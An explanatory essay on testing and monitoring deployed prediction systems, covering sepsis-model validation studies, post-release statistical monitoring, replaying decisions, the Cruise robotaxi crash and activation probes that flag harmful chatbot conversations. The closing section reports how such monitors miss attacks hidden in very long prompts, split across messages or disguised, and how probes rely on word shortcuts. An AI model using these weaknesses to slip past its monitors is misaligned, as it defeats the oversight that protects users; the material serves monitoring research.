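Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems that had all adjusted it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the old version at every site. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

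The threshold needed for 60% sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases, or raise many more alerts, than it expected. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. At one site, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and the 60% sensitivity doesn't include them.

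In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report a silent trial at a Massachusetts health system with nine hospitals. They trained the new version on about 250,000 local visits from 2023, then ran it on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under the first definition (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the second (2,366 cases) and 0.85 under the third (3,881 cases). Changing only the definition shifted the AUC by up to 0.09, so the choice of definition could account for a good part of the gap in the 2021 study.

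Epic's own figures for the new version are much closer to the test results. Epic reported an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 and said that, at a sensitivity of 60%, 14% to 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 and that 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. They suggest that local training may explain the close match.

But the AUC depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the new version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays in a Boston-area system. The researchers first counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. They then scored the model every hour on whether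 sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's accuracy because it discards false alerts earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also have much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days), so the model has fewer chances to raise a false alert about them. The drop was much smaller in the other two studies. Dutta and colleagues still found 0.84 when they scored individual predictions over eight hours. Local training may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being most common soon after patients arrive.

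| Test | Version | AUC per stay | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, unadjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, because an early false alert could silence a later true one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the same mute would silence the leak alarm about 7% of the time. If leaks were no more common in those hours than in others, sensitivity would fall from 91% to about 84%. It would fall further if false alarms and leaks both tend to follow pump restarts.

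The new version therefore ranks patients better than the old one, but most of its alerts are still false, and nobody has shown convincingly that it saves lives. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study of Epic's alarm suggests a benefit. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes, so the fall may only reflect staff becoming more alert to sepsis and recording more mild cases. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

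### When people act on the alarm

Once people respond to an alarm, they change the outcomes that testers use to judge it. Suppose the leak alarm can also detect the strain on a pipe before some leaks begin. Over ten years, nine leaks would have occurred without intervention, and the alarm warns before eight of them. Controllers lower the pressure each time and prevent six leaks. The records then count those six warnings as false alarms and contain only three leaks, two of them with a warning, so the alarm's sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 89%.

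The records can also make sensitivity look too high. Suppose the controllers prevent no leaks, but crews who inspect the line after an alarm find ten tiny seeps that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The records then contain 19 leaks, 18 of them with an alarm, and sensitivity appears to be 95%.

The sepsis tests have the second problem. Wong and colleagues' definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which helps create the case the alert appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They offer some reassurance, since sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. A silent trial of both versions would have avoided the problem, but the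 hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Good accuracy after release can be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors stop treating them. More of those patients die, and the model looks accurate. The paper also shows that a model whose probabilities are right both before and after release is of no use for choosing treatments. Similarly, suppose a pipeline monitor gives certain hours a 10% risk of a leak. If leaks occurred in 10% of such hours before controllers saw the warnings, and still do afterwards, the controllers' actions have prevented no leaks.

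Testers can avoid the problem by measuring harm, such as barrels spilled or patient deaths, and comparing people who have the alarm with people who don't. The most reliable method is a randomised trial. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials for medical AI but notes that they are expensive and that developers should first learn what they can from silent trials and existing records. A company with many pipelines could install the alarm on them in random order and compare the lines that have it with those that don't yet, but leaks are so rare that the trial would need a great many lines.

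Evaluators can also use records to estimate what would have happened if nobody had responded to the warnings. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, apply causal inference to this problem in medicine. The simplest version gives extra weight to the warnings that nobody acted on. Suppose controllers lowered the pressure after 80 of 100 warnings, and leaks followed two of the other 20. Each of those 20 stands for five warnings, so about ten leaks would have followed the 100 warnings if the controllers had done nothing. If leaks followed three of the 80 warnings they acted on, acting on all 100 would have left about four leaks and prevented about six.

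This assumes that the 20 warnings resembled the other 80. If controllers ignored the ones that looked least serious, ten is too low. The company can adjust for what the controllers saw on their screens if it recorded that information, but not for a hunch that nobody wrote down.

### Operational testing in the US military

A test that measures harm has to include the people who respond to the alarm. The US military has long required such tests, which it calls operational testing. US law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Major weapons programmes can't move beyond a limited first production run until they have completed it.

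The Defense Department extended its guidance to AI in two documents. A December 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A February 2025 guidebook covers earlier developmental testing, in which engineers check whether a system works as its designers intended.

A developmental test of the leak alarm might measure how often it detects a staged leak. An operational test would take place at three in the morning, with one controller on duty, a second alarm sounding and a radio that works badly in the hills, and would measure how much oil escaped before the pumps stopped. An accurate alarm could fail this test because its display is confusing or because the controller has no authority to shut down the line.

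Such exercises are slow and expensive because they need trained crews, realistic opponents and places to hold them. A supplier may also release a new version of the software before the test of the old one is over. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 46 people. He called some of its functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The argument against such cuts is that developers and the services that want the equipment have reasons to hurry, and an independent office is most useful when they do. Testers can avoid part of the cost by collecting data for both purposes in one exercise and repeating only the parts that a change might affect.

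### Measuring after release

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose replacing occasional manual checks with statistical tests. One set of tests looks for a change in the data. If it finds one, another set checks whether performance has fallen by more than a threshold τ that users choose in advance.

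A company that repeats an ordinary statistical test every month will eventually get a false result. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong report in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A sequential test keeps the overall chance of a wrong report below 5% no matter how often the company checks.

For the leak alarm, a simple sequential test compares two hypotheses: that the false alarm rate on the third pipeline is still 1%, and that it has doubled to 2%. The engineers start with the number 1. After each leak-free hour with an alarm, they multiply it by 0.02/0.01 = 2. After each leak-free hour without one, they multiply it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the expected value of the number stays at 1, because

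0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1.

The chance of the number ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The engineers can therefore check the number every hour and report a change if it reaches 20. If the rate has doubled, the number takes about a month on average to reach 20.

A fall in sensitivity takes far longer to detect. Suppose the alarm misses half of the leaks on the third pipeline instead of 9%. The engineers would multiply by 0.50/0.09 after each miss and by 0.50/0.91 after each catch. They would need more than five leaks on average to reach 20. At the old frequency of leaks, that would take about six years, during which the alarm would miss two or three. If crews staged one leak a month, the same test would take about half a year, which is a good reason to keep staging leaks after the alarm is in full use.

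*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports a study of four clinical AI systems in use. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, got worse earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. A hospital that tracks only the AUC would miss the worsening calibration, because the AUC depends on the order of the scores and stays the same if every stated risk doubles.

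### Getting more from a few checked cases

Measurement after release also needs someone to establish the right answers, which can be slow work. A hospital can have a computer apply a definition of sepsis to every record, but a physician's review is more reliable and takes much longer. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. Let g(x) be the computer's answer for a record x, and y the physician's. With N records in total, of which physicians review a random n, the estimate is

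(1/N) × Σ g(x) + (1/n) × Σ (y − g(x)),

where the first sum runs over all records and the second over the reviewed ones. The second term corrects the computer's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the computer's definition is poor.

Suppose an alarm has flagged 10,000 patients, and a computer review of their records finds sepsis in 20% of them. Physicians review 200 of these records. The computer had counted 40 of the 200 as sepsis, but the physicians count 32, disagreeing with it on ten records. Correcting the computer's overall figure by the difference between the two rates gives 20% + (16% − 20%) = 16%. The 200 physician reviews alone would also give 16%, but with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 3 points, which would take about 500 physician reviews to reach without the computer's results.

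The gain depends on how often the computer and the physicians agree, and the hospital would gain nothing if the computer's answers were no better than guesses. Prediction-powered monitoring applies the same correction within a sequential test, so a hospital can follow the error rate over time with a few reviews each week. The hospital has to choose those records at random and keep reviewing new ones, because the computer's definition may become less accurate. It also has to review some patients whom the alarm didn't flag, or it will learn nothing about missed cases. For the pipeline, the method could help sort out the causes of thousands of false alarms, but it can't make up for having too few real leaks.

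### Changes to the system, and gaps in current practice

A new gauge, threshold or model version, or a cut in the number of controllers, can invalidate earlier test results. After a software change, the engineers can first run the new version on the recorded leaks, then run it silently beside the old one for a month. They need to investigate only the hours when the two disagree. The hospitals in the study by Wong and colleagues instead switched to alerts from the new sepsis model and kept the old one running silently. This allowed a fair comparison, but only after doctors had begun to rely on the new model.

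An operator may not know that a change has occurred. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and check new features before they go into use. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. It focuses on generative AI, but many of the problems would be familiar to a pipeline company.

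The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted standards for any of this. They often didn't know what to measure, or what to do after detecting something unusual. One complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Incident databases exist, but each uses its own criteria, so a company can't easily learn from failures elsewhere. Buyers may also be unable to see a model's training data or internal workings, and logs that would help explain a failure may contain private information.

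Interaction with people was the subject of a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected it. The report describes these problems but gives no procedure for solving them.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this sequence legally required for systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, a provider may test it in real conditions under a plan that a national authority has approved. People affected by the test must normally give informed consent, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents.

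An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties, which were to start in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Oil is not listed, so a leak alarm for a gas pipeline could face duties that the invented company's alarm would not.

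The Act limits a real-world test to six months, which can be extended by another six. At a rate of one leak per 10,000 hours, a six-month test on one pipeline has only about a one in three chance of including any leaks.

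## Repeating a single decision after the fact

Suppose a leak begins on the third pipeline at 2 a.m. and the alarm stays silent all night. At 7 a.m. a crew smells oil, and the controllers stop the pumps. The alarm had scored the first hour of the leak at 47, just below its threshold of 50. The next day the engineers replay that hour by feeding its recorded readings back into the alarm, and this time the score is 52, high enough to set it off.

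### Why a decision may not come out the same twice

Some models choose their outputs partly at random. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens. It gives each candidate for the next token a score z_i. The software converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax formula that includes a setting T, called the temperature, and draws one token:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_k/T).

If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring candidate. At higher temperatures, a company using a language model to flag crew reports of possible leaks might see it flag a report one day and pass over the same report the next. The draws come from a random number generator, so anyone who knows its seed can repeat them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic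 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running language models that lets users set a seed for each request.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but answers can still vary because computers store only a limited number of digits. The resulting rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

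Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a language model can respond differently to the same request because the number of other people using the service varies. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the rounding errors in each user's answer. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the text then builds on a different token. The paper rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time, and a language model normally produces text without any step that depends on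 which core finishes first.

*The Unseen Variable* summarises a 2025 experiment in which the company, an AI developer, measured the effect. The researchers requested 1,000 answers to one prompt from Qwen3-235B, a large language model, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. When they replaced the routines for adding and multiplying with ones that keep the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Differently worded answers can reach the same conclusion, so a monitor that used only a final "flag" or "don't flag" might have varied much less.

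This remedy slows the model. According to LMSYS, Thinking Machines Lab reported a slowdown of 61.5%, and LMSYS's own version has an average slowdown of 34.35%. The results may also change with a different processor or software version. Investigators gain little by turning the remedy on only after an incident, because they probably can't reconstruct the batch that the original answer came from.

Rounding alone is unlikely to move the leak alarm's score from 47 to 52. A gap of that size usually means the system or its inputs have changed. The supplier may have updated the model, or someone may have edited its prompt or settings. A model with a memory may have carried something over from earlier hours. The model may also have looked up a maintenance schedule that a crew has since corrected. In this case, the readings from the outlet meter arrived twenty minutes late, so the alarm scored the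 hour without them. The database later filed them under the time they were measured, so the replay included them. When the engineers remove the late readings from the replay, the score is 47 again.

Other information may never have reached the database. The gauges on the third pipeline send a reading every second. If the archive keeps only one-minute averages, the short dips that the model received are lost. Records also tend to leave out the condition of the sensor, such as ice on a gauge or mud on a camera lens. The engineers could then reproduce the alarm's score exactly without learning that the readings were wrong.

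The surroundings can also react to what a system does. If the alarm had sounded at 3 a.m., the controllers might have slowed the pumps, which would have changed every later reading. A recording is therefore a reliable guide only until the replayed system acts differently from the original. This matters little in a silent trial, where nobody hears the alarm, but a great deal for a self-driving car. If the car brakes a tenth of a second earlier in the replay, it should receive every later image from a slightly different position, but the recording contains only the original images.

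### Three questions about one missed leak

People who ask for a replay may want to know any of three things, and each needs different data.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Does the same input give the same output? | The readings exactly as they arrived, with the model version, settings, memory and any random seed |
| How often would the alarm miss leaks like this one? | Many similar leaks, real or simulated, and an estimate of how common each kind is |
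| What would have happened if the alarm had sounded? | A model of how the oil, the pumps and the controllers would have responded |

The engineers can reproduce the output, so they can now change one input at a time to find the cause. They have already found that the late readings mattered. But they don't yet know what resulted from the miss, or whether it was a rare accident.

Making a system repeatable can hide how often it errs. Suppose a language model has a 10% chance of overlooking a particular crew report. With a fixed seed, it will overlook that report either every time or never, so an investigator who ran it a hundred times could not discover the 10% error rate.

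To estimate how much extra oil leaked because of the miss, the engineers need facts that the alarm never recorded. Suppose the pipe leaked 40 barrels an hour, so 200 barrels escaped between 2 and 7 a.m. The alarm scores each hour after it ends, so it would have sounded at 3. If the controllers had then taken 30 minutes to investigate and stop the pumps, 60 barrels would have escaped. But they get a false alarm about every four days and might have dismissed this one. If the chance of that was 40%, the expected loss with a working alarm is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 200 = 116 barrels. The engineers have to estimate the 40% by watching how controllers respond to other alarms, because they can't get it from replaying the readings.

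### Twenty replays of one leak

A single missed leak is too little data to estimate the alarm's miss rate with any precision. The observed rate is 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval overstates the evidence, since the engineers are studying this leak because the alarm missed it.

The engineers can learn more by varying the readings from the recorded hour. If the gauges are accurate to within 0.1 bar, they can make 20 copies of the readings as they arrived that night, add random errors of up to 0.1 bar, and run the alarm on each copy. If the alarm misses the leak in 6 copies, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 54%.

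Six misses is fewer than one might expect, because the alarm missed the unaltered hour and the added errors are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. If the score were a simple weighted sum of the readings, we would expect at least half of the copies to be misses, and six or fewer misses would occur at most 6% of the time. The low count may be due to chance, but the model may also respond erratically to small changes in the readings. In that case, the engineers should look at how it scores other hours close to the threshold.

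With 2,000 copies and 600 misses, the interval would narrow to between 28% and 32%, but the result would still describe only this leak, on this night, with slightly different gauge errors. The engineers might reasonably vary something else, such as the minute the leak begins. A leak that starts at 2:50 leaves only ten minutes of evidence in the first hour. If the alarm misses 13 of 20 copies with different start times, the estimated miss rate is 65%, with an interval of 41% to 85%.

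Both figures are valid, because each is based on a different definition of a similar leak. The interval accounts for random sampling from the chosen variations, but not for the effect of choosing those variations over others. To predict how often the alarm will miss such leaks in future, the engineers must also estimate how common each variation is. As in a withheld-event test, they should write down their choices before they see any results.

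Neither figure replaces the 8.6% miss rate from the company's records, in which the alarm missed 3 of 35 leaks. That rate covers leaks of every kind, while the replays start from a leak already known to be hard for the alarm.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it.

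Cruise (2024) released two investigations that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Exponent measured time from the moment the taxi touched the pedestrian:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian while the taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
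| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet before the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software begins to send braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again and drags her, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

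The record was good enough to explain why the taxi moved again. The software worked out where the impact had occurred from its latest estimate of the pedestrian's position. That estimate came from laser sensors that could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the contact as a side impact. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The taxi was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept its position as a place to stop. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

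Exponent could also rule out one plausible cause, the software's intermittent recognition of the pedestrian as a person in the last two seconds before contact. This made no difference to the decision to pull over, because the software responds in the same way to a collision with any object that isn't a vehicle. Its inaccurate tracking of her position did contribute, because it led the software to classify the contact as a side impact. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The collision therefore falls under ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise without a malfunction.

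Other parts of the analysis are less certain. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was accurate or complete. It lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and it concluded that nobody could assign the incident a single root cause. Cruise points out that Exponent identified the same causes as Cruise's internal analysis, but Exponent had read that analysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two investigations had been independent.

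A reconstruction of one crash also can't show how often the fault would recur. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company's explanation that the fault could appear after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating comparable circumstances, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA. In another NHTSA recall document, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

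This was the first time a Cruise vehicle had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. One such injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of one per 0.9 million miles to one per about 200 million miles. Cruise's narrower range, for a more specific kind of collision, had to come largely from the simulations and from its judgement about which circumstances were comparable, a choice the engineers who varied the leak also faced.

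The most disagreement was over what would have happened if the taxi had acted differently. Exponent calculated that the software would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. That was the moment she landed in the lane, so a system that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. The taxi took about half a second to react. Braking slightly sooner might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent didn't determine by how much. Cruise went further than this evidence when it wrote in its own summary that the taxi "unavoidably" struck her.

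By the same calculation, a taxi that began braking when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. Yet Exponent concludes in its summary that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. The published version is too heavily redacted for outsiders to see how these statements fit together.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the pedestrian had walked through the taxi's own lane a few seconds before the Nissan hit her. As she crossed it, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph over 2.6 seconds because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the taxi had slowed down, it would have been further back when the Nissan threw her into its lane. Almost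 five seconds before contact, the software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

The answer therefore depends on when the imagined taxi begins to behave differently and on the standard of comparison. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision. Koopman objects that the analysis switches between comparing the taxi with a human and with a machine, although developers promote such cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people.

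The drag is simpler, because a taxi that stayed where it first stopped would not have dragged anyone. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Koopman suggests that a car should wait for such help after a collision. The car's data can't show how much of the pedestrian's injury this would have prevented, because that is a medical question.

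### What to record

To replay a decision, the company has to record what the model received as well as what the sensors measured. For every hour, the log should contain each reading and when it arrived, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the model, software and hardware. If the system uses a prompt, a memory, a random seed or outside data, the log should include those too. To answer the other two questions, the company also has to record the condition of the sensors, what the controllers saw and did, and what crews later found.

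Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, recommend building such recording into military systems from the start, so that testers can collect data from exercises and real missions as well as formal tests. They also want testers to have rights to the decision software and its data, because suppliers' claims of confidentiality have already kept testers from seeing how several systems work. For systems too dangerous to test live, they propose allowing only the least risky functions at first and having the system record what it would have done with the others. Testers would still need a simulator or a later trial to estimate the consequences of those choices.

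A complete log is of little use if the right people can't see it in time. Within minutes of the San Francisco crash, the taxi sent Cruise a 14-second video that ended before the drag. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until 6:28, when it finished processing the rest of the car's data. By then Cruise had issued a press release that didn't mention the drag, and an engineer had worked out from other data, at 3:45, that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Beyond the data download, Koopman found no mention of a methodical effort to preserve evidence such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs.

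The amount of data to store varies enormously between systems. If the third pipeline has 20 gauges and each sends an eight-byte reading every second, a year of readings takes up about 5 gigabytes, so the company can keep everything. A car with nine cameras that each produce 5 megabytes a second would produce 162 gigabytes an hour. A fleet of 950 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would produce about 1.5 million gigabytes a day.

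Developers can reduce this by keeping full data for a short time and saving it permanently only when an event such as hard braking or an alarm triggers a recording. But a system that fails to detect an event may also fail to record it. The missed leak set off no alarm, so a log that kept only the hours around alarms would have lost the data from it. The company should therefore keep full data long enough for people to discover what the system missed, and permanently save a random sample of ordinary hours for comparison.

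Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system could become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and by the organisation that uses the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

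For other systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of every input, the model version or the random seed, so a provider might comply and still be unable to replay a decision. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set different rules. If a crew discovered a slow leak eight months after it began, a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the records of the hour it started.

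Keeping data longer increases the risk to privacy. A car's cameras film people without their consent, and a language model's logs can contain users' medical or financial details. Blurring faces before storage protects passers-by, but it changes the images, so the software may not make the same decision in a replay. Encrypting the original data and limiting who can open it avoids this problem, as long as the company also records who looked at what. At Cruise, investigators could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had viewed the photographs showing that the taxi had moved.

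## Monitors of language models, built on one kind of text and used on another

Companies that run chatbots want to find the few conversations in which someone might come to serious harm or is trying to cause it. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are of this kind, which is one in 10,000, the same frequency as the leaks. Nobody can read all million, so a monitor has to pick out the 100. Its developers often have to build it before they have many real examples. They may train it on conversations generated by a language model, then use it on messages from real people.

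A second language model can monitor a chatbot, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this could double the cost of running the service. They and others have therefore turned to activation probes, which reuse calculations the chatbot has already made.

### How an activation probe works

To write a reply, a language model passes every token of the conversation through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the token into a new list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, each list has 8,192 numbers. A probe takes the lists from one layer, often near the middle. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives token j a score v_j. It then averages the scores of all n tokens:

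z = (1/n) × Σ v_j.

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a probability, and the probe flags the conversation if that probability exceeds a threshold. Training sets the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

A plain average gives "the" as much influence as "poison". An attention probe learns a second set of weights, which give each token a relevance r_j, and calculates a weighted average:

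z = Σ α_j × v_j, where α_j = e^(r_j) / Σ e^(r_k).

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an attention probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. The probe needs so few only because the chatbot has to calculate the activations anyway. A company that rents its chatbot from a supplier usually can't see these activations, so it would have to ask the supplier to run the probe.

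### Training on invented conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical or investment advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages. It first invented pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and a school composting project losing its volunteers, then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. The researchers used pairs because GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words. Even so, a classifier that only counted words was right on 88.9% of the training data.

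They then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The attention probe averaged an AUC of 0.916. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. In the service with a million conversations a day, the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes conversations and the language model 55, and each would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

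Real traffic could be harder to monitor than the test data, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases. A sensitivity "at 1%" also assumes a threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms on those data, but an operator has to set the threshold in advance. The probes' predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies much better on some datasets than on others, so a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on one kind of text might give a different rate on another.

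Two of the datasets played no part in development, so they provide the best evidence about unfamiliar text. The probes beat every language-model classifier except Llama-3.3-70B on the attempts to provoke harmful answers. On the mental health posts, however, they did worse than nearly all the classifiers, and the researchers don't know why.

The probe had learned more than vocabulary, since it did far better on the test datasets than a classifier based on word counts. But it still used some words as shortcuts. When someone asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", the probe classified the message as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". The probe could also give a harmful request a lower score when it came at the end of a question about a holiday itinerary.

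GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned its standard for high stakes. Human reviewers agreed with its labels on 84% to 93% of samples in four of the datasets, slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

Probes improved with some training on the kind of text they would be used on. McKenzie and colleagues started with probes trained on the invented messages and trained them further on samples, half of them high-stakes, from the outside datasets. As few as 32 samples improved the average AUC, and with more, the probes outperformed the best language-model classifier. The invented messages remained useful even when the researchers added 256 outside samples. The comparison with the classifier favours the probes, though, because the researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training.

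Thirty-two samples can also be hard to find. Sixteen of them have to be high-stakes, and if one conversation in 10,000 is high-stakes, reviewers would have to read about 160,000 conversations chosen at random. They could instead read the conversations the probe scores highest, but then they would rarely find examples of the kind it misses.

### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, then ran the probes on several other kinds of input. In one kind, a harmful request came before, after or in the middle of a huge amount of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts they used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

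| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Multi-message attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
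| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

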